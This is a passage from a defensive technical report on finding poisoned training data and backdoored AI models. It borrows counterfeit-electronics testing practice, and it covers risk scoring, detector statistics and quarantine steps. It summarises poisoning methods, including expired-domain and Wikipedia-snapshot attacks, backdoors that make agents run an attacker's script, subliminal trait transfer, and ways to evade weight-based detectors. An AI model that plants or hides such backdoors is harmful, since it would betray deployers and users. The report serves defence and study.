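- The dataset contains poisoned examples from the start, usually because somebody planted them on web pages that the publisher collected.
- A contractor or another AI model supplies poisoned examples for fine-tuning.

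Comparing the data with the original solves only the first problem, because in the other two cases the original is itself poisoned. TrojAI didn't try to find poisoned examples in datasets. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any one organisation to vet all the outside data it uses.

### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

If a dataset comes as ordinary files, an organisation can check their hashes and signatures as it would for a model. But many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and republishing the pictures would be expensive or raise copyright problems. Each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after the publisher chose them, so the pictures may have changed even if the list is authentic.

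Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied ten web-scale datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). In 2022, an attacker with $1,000 to spend on expired domains could have replaced between 0.02 and 0.79 percent of the images in each dataset. Earlier experiments had planted backdoors by poisoning about 0.01 percent of similar data. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired. The researchers knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

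They recommended that publishers list a hash of each picture beside its address, so that users can discard any picture that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets now have these hashes, and the most common download program has an option to check them, but users have to make sure it is on. Two older datasets already had hashes, but for each of them, only one of the six most popular download scripts checked them.

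This protection can also reject images that have changed for innocent reasons. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Resizing a picture or saving it in another format changes its hash. A user who accepted only exact matches would lose two-thirds of the dataset. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a picture to match one. An organisation that expects to reuse a dataset can avoid some of this loss by keeping its own copy of the pictures, if the law allows.

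Hashes also can't reveal changes made before someone calculated them. Many text datasets, for example, include the snapshots that Wikipedia regularly publishes of its articles. If a malicious edit is present when the snapshot program reaches the article, it stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles this way, ignoring obstacles such as limits on how fast one person can edit. Waiting a day before finalising each snapshot, and including trusted editors' corrections, would raise the share of bad edits removed from about 50 to 90 percent.

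### How few documents it takes

Until recently, researchers usually measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data, so a larger dataset seemed safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with more text for the larger models. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data.

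Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens, to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The increase was over 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

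| Model size | Training text, in tokens | Share of it in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how well the backdoor worked.

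However, the figure of 250 doesn't apply to every backdoor. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the experiments that trained models from scratch didn't include the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In another model, the backdoor gradually weakened as training continued on clean data.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the later training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch, poisoning only this initial training data, and then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's script. With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 93 percent of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and for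 10.5 percent when it was a rare string of symbols. The poisoned models scored about the same as a clean model on ordinary tests.

That experiment used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the agent issued the command for only 1.4 percent of prompts in a single training run. A backdoor that survives an agent's full training therefore seems to need many more than 250 documents to work reliably, although 2,500 had some effect.

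Poisoned text also has to get into the dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a comment posted on a public web page would do so. It found comment sections on 3.4 percent of pages. In simulations, 71.9 percent of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those survived the usual filters for language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of about 0.13 percent per page, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would have to try about 190,000.

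The filters removed most planted comments but also most pages with ordinary comments, so they weren't really detecting poison. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. The rewriting removed gibberish and similar attacks but preserved about two-thirds of false claims.

It's unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the backdoor worked better in larger models. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, and larger models kept less of it after instruction training. The results may differ because the two groups planted different behaviours. Neither group tested models anywhere near the size of today's best.

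### Why sampling doesn't work

Electronics buyers often test only a sample of parts from each lot. If a fraction *p* of the lot is fake, the chance that *n* randomly chosen parts include no fakes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 10 percent fakes and 29 parts, this is 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047, so the sample has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one fake.

| Lot | Share that is bad | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
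|---|---|---|
| Parts, 1 in 10 fake | 10% | 29 |
| Parts, 1 in 100 fake | 1% | 299 |
| 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 250 poisoned | 5% | 59 |
| 100 million web documents, 250 poisoned | 0.00025% | 1.2 million |

One person reading a document a minute would need about ten years of full-time work to read 1.2 million. About three of those documents would be poisoned, and the reader would have to recognise at least one. If readers recognise one poisoned document in ten, they need to read 12 million.

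Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents, so the inspectors would have to remove at least 150 of the 250 to get down to that number. Finding that many by random reading alone would mean reading about 60 million documents. Recognising even one would help a great deal, though, because it might reveal the trigger and let them search the rest of the dataset for it.

Sampling works for manufactured parts because the damage usually depends on how many are fake. A lot with one fake in 400,000 is good by any ordinary standard, but a web dataset with the same share of poisoned documents can produce a backdoored model. Sampling is therefore not a reliable check for such sparse poisoning, though it can show that somebody has substituted a large part of a dataset. If 10 percent of the examples differ from a trusted copy, comparing 29 randomly chosen examples will probably reveal it. People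 can read a large enough sample of a smaller fine-tuning dataset, or even all of it, but they may not recognise the poisoned examples.

### Searching for unusual examples

Software can scan every document, but false alarms then become the main problem. A filter that wrongly flags 1 percent of clean documents will flag about a million in a dataset of 100 million, and at most 250 of the flagged documents will be poisoned.

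A search for near-duplicates, documents that share many word sequences, can catch an attacker who posts the same text repeatedly, but it did not change how many planted comments survived in Graf and colleagues' test. Hu and colleagues avoided repetition by combining 10,000 topics with up to 50 writing styles. But all of their poisoned documents contained the same web address, so a search for rare addresses that recur beside commands might have found them.

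Obvious triggers are much easier to find. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two filters on a dataset in which the poisoned examples contained the made-up word "BadMagick". One filter compared word frequencies with those in a reference dataset, and the other asked a language model to judge each example. Both caught every poisoned example. The word-frequency filter flagged no clean examples, while the language model flagged 6 percent of them.

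Less obvious poisoned examples can look more normal than clean data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that flags text with unusually high perplexity. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, the filter caught 2.8 percent of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in two others. In all three, the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text.

A second filter measured how poorly a model predicted each answer after training on the data. Its AUC was 0.00 on two of the datasets, which means it ranked every poisoned example as less suspicious than every clean one. Reversing the ranking would have separated them perfectly, but an inspector wouldn't know in advance to do this, so it makes sense to examine both ends of the ranking.

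Poisoned examples can be just as hard to find in crowdsourced data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model judge on contributed examples. Most configurations detected none of the poisoned examples, because they resembled ordinary questions and answers on the subject.

### Looking at how a model represents the data

Two methods from 2018, spectral signatures and activation clustering, look for poison in a model's activations instead of in the text or pictures. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, most backdoor defences began with image classifiers. These two methods suit classifiers because they examine one label at a time. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes how both work and applies them to medical images.

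For spectral signatures, the inspector does the following:

1. Run every example with a given label through a model trained on the dataset, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Subtract the average, and find the direction in which the results vary most.
3. Score each example by the square of its position along that direction, and inspect the highest scores.

Suppose 95 clean examples are at 0 along this direction and five poisoned ones are at 10. The average is 0.5, so each clean example scores 0.25 and each poisoned one scores 90.25. The method works less well if the poison has little effect on the activations, or if clean examples vary more for some other reason.

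Activation clustering compresses the model's activations for each example to a few numbers, then splits the examples into two groups. A small, separate group may be poisoned. But the usual algorithm always produces two groups, even from clean data, so the inspector needs a rule for deciding when the smaller group is suspicious. This rule reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them.

### Estimating each example's influence

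An inspector can also use influence functions to estimate how much each training example affects the model. An influence function estimates how the model's error on trusted examples would change if one training example counted slightly more. Poisoned examples should have a large influence, since a few of them have to change the model's behaviour.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) used this method on training data for text summarisation models. Between 87 and 89 percent of the poisoned examples were in the most influential fifth of the dataset. In a dataset of 10,000 examples with 100 poisoned, a reviewer who read the 2,000 most influential would see about 88 of the poisoned ones, and a reviewer who read only the top 1,000 would see about 72. This usefully reduces the work of checking a fine-tuning dataset, but a fifth of a web dataset is still far too much to read.

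*GradSentry* (2026) examines the change each example would make to the model's weights during fine-tuning. The changes from poisoned examples were less concentrated in a few directions than those from clean ones, and filtering on this difference worked across several datasets and attacks. Nobody has shown that it works on the much larger datasets used for initial training.

Tracing poisoned examples is easier after something has gone wrong. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) started with a prompt that had triggered a backdoor and searched a training set of 5,000 examples for the 5 percent responsible. Its method, which uses the model's internal representations, found them with almost perfect precision. Older gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. Nobody has such a prompt yet during incoming inspection, so this method is more useful for investigating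 a failure.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these searches assume that something about the poisoned examples is unusual. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used much the same experiment:

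1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. Fine-tune a second copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without mentioning cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often says cats. A person reading the data would see only numbers.

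Cloud and colleagues found that this depended on the teacher and student sharing the same base model. Their explanation was that when a student has the same starting weights as its teacher, learning to imitate the teacher's output makes it more like the teacher in other ways too. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found a much weaker effect even without a shared base model. When teacher and student came from the same small model, 97 percent of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, only 19 percent did, typically by 0.8 points. Using a teacher from an unrelated model therefore greatly reduces the risk from number lists but may not remove it.

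The effect can also depend on the instruction the model is given. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student trained with the instruction "You are ChatGPT" mentioned wolves in 98 percent of its answers when it had the same instruction, but in only 13 percent without it. An inspector testing such a model should use the instructions that appear in the training data. Nief and colleagues found no transfer when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using a LoRA adapter, but Tang and colleagues found transfer when they fine-tuned all the weights of a smaller model.

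Ordinary text can carry traits between unrelated models more easily. Draganov and colleagues told a teacher model to feel positively about a subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to general instructions. They removed every answer with a detectable reference to the subject and trained student models on the rest. In one test, students from the Llama and Qwen families named Reagan in 74 and 96 percent of answers, respectively, to questions about their favourites, compared with none after training on clean data.

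No filter caught more than 6 percent of these examples, about the same as the share of clean data it wrongly flagged. This was true even when the language model judge had a full description of the attack. The table shows how often one student, GPT-4.1 Mini, still named the chosen subject after various defences:

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing 10% of examples at random | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
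| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Classifier trained on the actual poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Rewriting every answer with another model | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

These datasets were entirely poisoned, so methods that look for an unusual minority had no clean majority for comparison. The attack's strength also depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, unlike in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The attack is therefore a bigger concern when one supplier provides much of the fine-tuning data than when an outsider plants a few documents on the web.

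An organisation that has several independent datasets for the same task can also use consensus decoding. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes this method, which can keep a trait out of a model's answers if only a minority of the datasets carry it. The method doesn't prevent the model from learning the trait from any single dataset.

### Training a trial model

Since poisoned data may look normal, an organisation can train a small model on the dataset and test that model for hidden behaviour. This is practical for fine-tuning data, but for web data the organisation would need to train on most of the dataset. If a dataset had 250 poisoned documents, a 1 percent sample would contain only two or three, too few to plant a backdoor. A small model may also learn the hidden behaviour less well than a large one. In Hu and colleagues' main test, the backdoor worked on 93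 percent of prompts in the largest model but only 13 percent in the smallest.

Testing a new supplier's data separately, before mixing it with other data, can miss a backdoor, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning*. In their main experiment, a teacher model instructed to answer in German produced 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests from a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for users with other names to the training data, the student answered in German 72 percent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

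They found the same pattern in other settings:

| Poisoned data | Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data alone | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking teacher | Answers in German | 0% | 72% |
| Obsolete bird names | Answers like a person from the 19th century | 8% | 72% |
| Examples of cheating on tests | Gives misaligned answers | 7% | 16% |
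| Pictures of digits with a white patch and a false label | Misreads other digits as 7 | 10% | 61% |

Clarke and colleagues suggest that if every example contains the trigger, the model tends to link the behaviour to the task, because the data doesn't separate the trigger's effect from the task's. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger would separate the two, so the model would link the behaviour to the trigger instead. The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data.

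A deployer should therefore run the trial on the same mixture it will use for the final model. The deployer can also list words and phrases that are common in the supplier's data but rare in its own, and include them in the test prompts. In the German experiment, this list would have immediately revealed the name Michael, although a real attacker could choose a less obvious trigger.

The tests can still miss the behaviour. Draganov and colleagues asked models direct questions about their preferences, and a language model judged whether anything seemed wrong. The judge flagged a problem in every test of a model with a constant pro-Reagan bias, but also in 30 percent of tests of a clean model. The judge did much worse when the bias appeared only in response to a trigger.

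### Provenance records for datasets

Because data inspection misses so much, the record of where the data came from is especially important. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight, since clean training later on may not remove a backdoor. A bill of materials may give only a dataset's name, which is not much help when somebody discovers poison in it. A more useful record would contain the following:

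| Type of data | What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of web addresses | The hash of each file and the date somebody calculated it | Detecting later changes |
| Web text | The address and collection date of each document, and the filters applied | Removing everything from a compromised site |
| Contractors' examples | Who wrote each example, and in which batch | Withdrawing one person's work |
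| Examples from an AI model | The model's exact version and base model, and all its instructions | Judging the risk of subliminal learning |

The teacher model's instructions are easy to overlook. In the subliminal learning experiments, they contained the clearest evidence of the trait but were not part of the training data. A supplier could leave them out of the record or lie about them, even if it signs the record. If the teacher is an open model, the organisation can verify it and generate the examples itself instead of relying on the supplier.

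## Deciding how much to inspect and whether to accept

Running every available test on a model would often cost more than the model is worth, and a model that passed them all could still have a backdoor. A deployer therefore has to decide how much to inspect each model and what to do with the results.

### How electronics laboratories match tests to risk

AS6171, the standard for laboratories that test for counterfeit parts, bases the amount of testing on risk. It covers parts that a buyer can't trace to the original manufacturer. According to SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard; General Requirements, Suspect/Counterfeit, Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical Parts* (2016), buyers should rely on it only when better options, such as buying from an authorized source or redesigning the product, are unavailable or inadequate. The standard also states that "No amount of testing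 can confirm an item as authentic", because that would take an unbroken chain of custody.

Azarian (2022), in *SAE AS6171*, lists three main factors in the risk score:

- **The supplier:** how likely is the part to be counterfeit?
- **The part:** what is the worst effect on the product if the part fails?
- **The product:** what is the worst that could happen if the product fails?

The score also takes into account how available the part is and whether anyone has reported problems with it. The result places the part in one of five tiers, from very low to critical.

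The laboratory then chooses tests to suit the risk tier. AS6171 lists 69 defects that may indicate a counterfeit, such as traces of old markings or missing internal wires. The counterfeit defect coverage of a set of tests is the average confidence that the set would detect each relevant defect. The target for moderate risk is 65 percent. A sample set for a complex chip in this tier has five visual checks, two X-ray tests of materials, an X-ray image, an internal inspection and a basic electrical test. Laboratories use this set by default when they have no information about risk.

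A set of tests can have high average coverage and still miss a defect completely. If it detects nine defects with 95 percent confidence and a tenth not at all, its coverage is 85.5 percent. SAE International's *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016) therefore also lists the defects that the tests miss completely and those they detect with less than the target confidence. For every tier except critical, it lets a laboratory look for the tests that give the best coverage within a limit on cost and time.

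The 2016 method doesn't rate how well tests detect tampered chips, which are the closest equivalent to a backdoored model. SAE's 2026 update is meant to start closing this gap. Azarian, in *An Update on the SAE AS6171 Standards*, says the update adds tampered parts and complete assemblies to the standard's scope and changes the list of defects. One new test, netlist assurance, reconstructs a chip's circuit from the physical part and analyses it for hidden functions.

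In April 2026, Das reported that many of the revised documents were finished and waiting for a joint release, but that the one with the coverage figures was still in development. The University of Maryland's *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park* (2026) included a course on the updates in June and a talk on SAE's online tool for choosing tests.

### A scoring scheme for models

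AI seems to have no comparable list of defects with a detection rate for each test. A deployer can still borrow the three-part risk score:

| Points | Source | What the model may access | Harm if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer's own release, with a verified hash or signature | Only its input, with no network or tools | A minor, reversible mistake |
| 1 | A known converter or fine-tuner | Private data, or software that acts on its answers | Serious loss of money or privacy |
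| 2 | An anonymous account, or an origin nobody can verify | Commands, passwords or keys, or the ability to send data out | Injury, or damage that spreads to customers |

The total determines the inspection:

| Total | Inspection |
|---|---|
| 0–1 (low) | Verify the hash or signature, inspect the files and template, and test accuracy in the form the organisation will deploy |
| 2–3 (moderate) | Also confirm the base model, compare the model's outputs with the base model's, and scan for triggers |
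| 4–6 (high) | Also compare the weights with clean fine-tunes, add a scanner that works in a different way, and examine the training data if the supplier will share it |

The points give only a rough ranking, and an organisation should adjust them to its own circumstances. The source mostly affects how likely a backdoor is, while access and harm affect how much damage it could do. A model that scores 2 for both access and harm should get the full inspection whatever its source, because even a genuine developer can release a backdoored model.

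Suppose a company downloads a small classifier from its developer to sort customer emails by topic. The classifier runs offline, and staff read every email anyway. The classifier scores 0 on all three factors, so the company can verify the file, inspect the package and measure accuracy on its own emails. A trigger scan would add little, since a trigger could at worst misfile an email. If the company used a similar classifier to block fraudulent payments, an attacker would have a reason to plant a trigger, and the score would rise.

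Now suppose the company builds a coding agent on a fine-tuned model from an anonymous account. The agent can run commands, read the company's keys and change code that goes to customers. It scores 6 and needs every test in the table.

Changing the plan would probably reduce the risk more than testing would. The company could fine-tune the developer's official model itself, which would lower the source score to 0. It could also run the agent without keys or network access and have an engineer review its code, which would lower the access score to 1. Together, these changes would lower the total from 6 to 3. SAE's advice to seek a better source or redesign the product before resorting to testing applies here too.

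### What a flag and a pass are worth

The meaning of a test result depends on how common backdoors are. Take a detector that finds 85 percent of backdoored models and flags 2.2 percent of clean ones, the rates Bulut measured by analysing the weights of a small model's fine-tunes. If 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, the detector would sort 10,000 models like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
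| Backdoored | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Clean | 218 | 9,682 | 9,900 |
| Total | 303 | 9,697 | 10,000 |

A flagged model has about a 28 percent chance (85 in 303) of being backdoored. A model that passes still has about a 0.15 percent chance (15 in 9,697).

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any starting rate *p*:

P(backdoor | flag) = 0.85*p* / (0.85*p* + 0.022(1 − *p*))

If only 1 model in 50,000 has a backdoor, about 1 in 1,300 flagged models (0.077 percent) would have one. Passing the test would lower a model's chance of having a backdoor from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 326,000.

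A pass is much weaker evidence than a flag. A flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.85/0.022, or about 39, while a pass divides them by only 0.978/0.15, or about 6.5.

Nobody knows the true starting rate. Malspark's count of about one malicious repository in 45,000 suggests that attacks are rare, but that scan could not have found a backdoor in the weights. A hub-wide average is also weak evidence about a model that a stranger has recommended to a particular company. It is safer to try several starting rates and see whether the decision changes.

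This calculation also needs a false positive rate. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) found that almost all published defences had been tested only on backdoored models. Without results on clean models, a deployer can't tell how likely a flagged model is to be backdoored.

### How far to trust the rates

The 2.2 percent false alarm rate comes from 7 false alarms among 320 clean models, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.5 percent. If 1 model in 100 is backdoored, the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor could therefore be anywhere from 16 to 49 percent. The detection rate is even less certain, because 40 out of 47 is consistent with a true rate between about 72 and 94 percent.

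These ranges account only for chance. A bigger problem is that both rates apply to only one kind of backdoor. At the detection rate of 6 in 15 that Bulut found for extra requests to another server, the chance of a backdoor would be about 16 percent after a flag and about 0.6 percent after a pass. The method never caught one-character changes, so for those a pass would leave the chance unchanged at about 1 percent.

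The false positive rate may not carry over either. Bulut's clean comparison models matched the models under review in kind of task and training settings. A supplier's model may differ in both, and Khilar's false alarms came from a mismatch in training.

An attacker who knows the test can make its published detection rate meaningless. Khilar tried three successive rules for choosing which weights to examine, all based on how much the suspect model's weights had changed. The attacker controls those changes, and Khilar broke each rule with a different low-effort attack. In models trained to suppress the final method's measurement, the trigger did not rank first overall, although it still did in some individual parts of the network. A deployer can make such attacks harder by not telling suppliers exactly which tests it uses, but it should assume that a determined attacker knows the published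 ones.

### When a second test helps

Suppose a deployer runs two tests, each with the same 85 and 2.2 percent rates, and 1 model in 100 is backdoored. The first three rows of the table assume that the tests' errors are unrelated:

| Rule | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Chance of a backdoor after a flag | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 85% | 2.2% | 28% | 0.15% |
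| Flag if either test does | 98% | 4.4% | 18% | 0.02% |
| Flag only if both tests do | 72% | 0.05% | 94% | 0.28% |
| Flag if either does, but both miss the same backdoors | 85% | 4.4% | 16% | 0.16% |

A deployer can make a pass more reliable by accepting only models that pass both tests, or make a flag more reliable by rejecting only models that both tests flag, but neither rule does both. For a high-risk model, a deployer might use the first rule and investigate any flag with a third test. Running a second test only on flagged models would clear up false alarms but wouldn't catch backdoors that the first test missed.

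In the last row, the second test doubles the false alarms and finds nothing new. Two scanners that look for a fixed output, for example, both miss backdoors whose output varies. Tests that examine different things work better together. Comparing outputs caught most of the backdoored adapters that Bulut's weight analysis missed.

False alarms can overlap as well, as they did in TrojAI, so requiring two flags may not clear them.

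Gaps in test coverage matter more than the number of tests. To find them, a deployer can adapt AS6171's list of missed defects by writing down the kinds of tampering it is worried about, noting which tests have detected each one, and looking for kinds that no test covers.

### What theory says about undetectable backdoors

Better tests can't catch every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, in two situations, the bank may be unable to detect the backdoor.

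If the bank can only run the classifier, the company can hide a check for a digital signature in any model. If a slightly altered application carries a valid signature, the check changes the model's answer. Finding such an application without the company's key would be as hard as forging a signature. This proof doesn't cover an inspector who can read the weights.

A company that trains a model can hide a backdoor in some simple networks even from an inspector who has the weights and all the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but secretly chooses the "random" numbers the procedure uses. To tell the backdoored model from a clean one, the inspector would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. The original proof covers networks with a single hidden layer and a related method. Khilar cites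 later work that extends such results to some pretrained image models, and other work on a type of deep network in which even unlimited computing power wouldn't help the inspector.

Pichler and colleagues study whether one detector could work against every possible attack. In their model, an attacker replaces some of the training examples, and the detector must determine whether this happened. They prove that if there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector there is some attack that it detects no better than chance. This holds even if the detector has the training data and an exact description of clean data.

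When the number of possible examples, |*X*|, is finite, the number of training examples *N* must satisfy

*N* ≥ ½ ln 2α + √(¼(ln 2α)² + (β|*X*| − 1) ln(1/2α))

Here α is the error rate the detector has to achieve, and β is how much the clean and poisoned data may overlap. If α is 5 percent and β is 10 percent, *N* must be at least 479 for a simple table with a million possible rows. With the same values, *N* must be more than 10⁹⁴³ for greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, because there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images.

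Universal detection is therefore infeasible for realistic data, but Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific cases. A detector has to rely on some assumption about the attack, such as BAIT's assumption that the output is fixed.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano et al., 2024) studies when defence against backdoors is possible. It requires the attacker's strategy to work for a randomly chosen trigger, so the attacker can't pick one that is especially easy to hide. The defender must recognise the trigger when it arrives, so this is closer to monitoring than to incoming inspection. With unlimited computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning the kind of function the model computes. With realistic limits on computing, defence is easier than learning for some kinds of function. Defence is impossible when the functions are complex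 enough to support obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how.

How the attacker plants the backdoor also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training data. Such a backdoor works only if ordinary training learns the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule by running the same training, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to plant this way.

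Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the trigger rule depended on a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule rose together. When it depended on a cryptographically hard problem, both stayed at chance. These tests measured whether a defender can reconstruct a trigger rule, not whether a defender can tell that a model has one. Someone inspecting a model before accepting it rarely has labelled examples of the trigger, so the result is more useful after an incident.

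The undetectable backdoors in these proofs require control over the training process or the weights. Whoever uploads a fine-tuned model has that control, while someone who only posts poisoned text on the web doesn't. A clean scan should therefore count for less when a stranger produced the weights. The proofs mean that no set of tests can certify an arbitrary model as free of backdoors. Testing is still worthwhile because many attackers will use simpler methods, and the proofs don't show that anyone has planted an undetectable backdoor in a large language model.

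### Accept, restrict, retrain or reject

Since some risk always remains, the deployer has to compare it with the cost of the alternatives. Suppose a backdoor in the coding agent would cost the company $10 million, and fine-tuning the official model in-house would cost $5,000. If 1 model in 100 is backdoored, a model that passes inspection still has a 0.15 percent chance of being backdoored. The expected loss is about $15,000, so the company should do its own fine-tuning. If 1 in 50,000 is backdoored, the expected loss after a pass is only about $31. A flag would raise it to about $7,700, which is more than fine-tuning would cost, even though the flag is almost certainly a false alarm.

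The table suggests a decision for each result:

| Result | Low score | Moderate score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing found | Accept | Accept with only the permissions the job needs | Restrict and monitor, or retrain |
| A flag that nobody has confirmed | Test again in a different way | Restrict until further tests are done, or retrain | Retrain or reject |
| Confirmed hidden behaviour | Reject | Reject | Reject |

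**Restricting a model** limits what a backdoor can do if the tests missed it. The coding agent could work in an isolated copy of the code, without passwords, and contact only approved addresses. Monitoring may still catch the backdoor when somebody uses it. Reese and colleagues recommend filtering inputs and outputs and watching continuously for unusual behaviour, as well as checking data and provenance, because no single safeguard is enough.

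**Retraining** means starting again from a verified copy of the base model. Training the suspect model a little further is not enough, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive it. The deployer also needs trusted data, because the supplier's dataset could plant the same backdoor again.

**Repairing the model** is an alternative to rejecting it, but defenders can't be certain that a repaired model is clean. TrojAI added research on removing backdoors in 2022, aiming to make tampered models usable again. Reese and colleagues conclude that the methods can reduce the threat, but that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model remains unsolved. A deployer that must use a repaired model should restrict it as if the backdoor were still there.

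Test results and records sometimes conflict. Reynolds's *Evaluating Risk When Evidence Diverges* describes an old chip that passed visual, destructive and electrical tests at an accredited laboratory. The original manufacturer's successor could find no record of the lot and advised treating it as suspect. Missing records are weak evidence of a fake when a product is old, but the tests couldn't prove that the chip was genuine. The same could happen with a model whose developer has closed and taken its hashes offline. If the model passes its tests, the deployer could reasonably use it for low-risk work, but should give it the same source score as any other model whose origin nobody can verify.

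People can also interpret the same findings differently. *Unmasking the True Cost of Counterfeit Electronics* (George, DiMase and Walters) reports that laboratories consistently find the same defects in parts but often disagree about whether they indicate a counterfeit. In one of its cases, about $1.8 million of parts could lead to $10 million to $20 million in total costs, mainly because uncertainty about the results widened the investigation. A deployer can avoid some of this by deciding before testing which results would lead to rejection and who can make an exception.

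## Quarantining and reporting a suspect artifact

Rejecting a tampered model protects only the organisation that tested it. Other people may be running the same files, so a deployer with good evidence of tampering should preserve that evidence and warn them. Electronics buyers have shared similar warnings for decades, and their experience shows that a reporting system can work badly even when the law requires people to use it.

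### What to do with a suspect artifact

1. **Stop using it.** Block its hash wherever the organisation stores or loads models, so that nobody restarts it by accident. If the files carried malware, disconnect the affected machines and replace every password and key they could read. Copy a machine's memory before switching it off, because a restart can erase evidence.
2. **Keep the exact files.** Save the whole pinned version, including the template, scripts and model card. Record each file's hash, the account, the commit, the download date and the test results. Store everything where nobody can change it or load it by mistake. A model behind an API leaves no files, so save the requests, answers and bills instead.
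3. **Find every copy and descendant.** Search servers, caches and backups for the hashes, then search training records for anything made from the artifact. This includes fine-tunes, merges and quantized versions, as well as datasets that a suspect model generated. For a poisoned dataset, start with every model trained on it.
4. **Tell the hub and the maker.** The hub can stop further downloads, and the maker can say whether the file is really theirs. If the maker is a suspect, tell the hub first.
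5. **Publish identifiers that others can search for.** These should include the repository, the commit and the hash of every file.

The third step is the hardest, because searching for hashes won't find converted or fine-tuned copies of a model. To find those, the organisation has to rely on its own records or compare weights. If it never recorded which base model each team used, it will have to work that out during an emergency.

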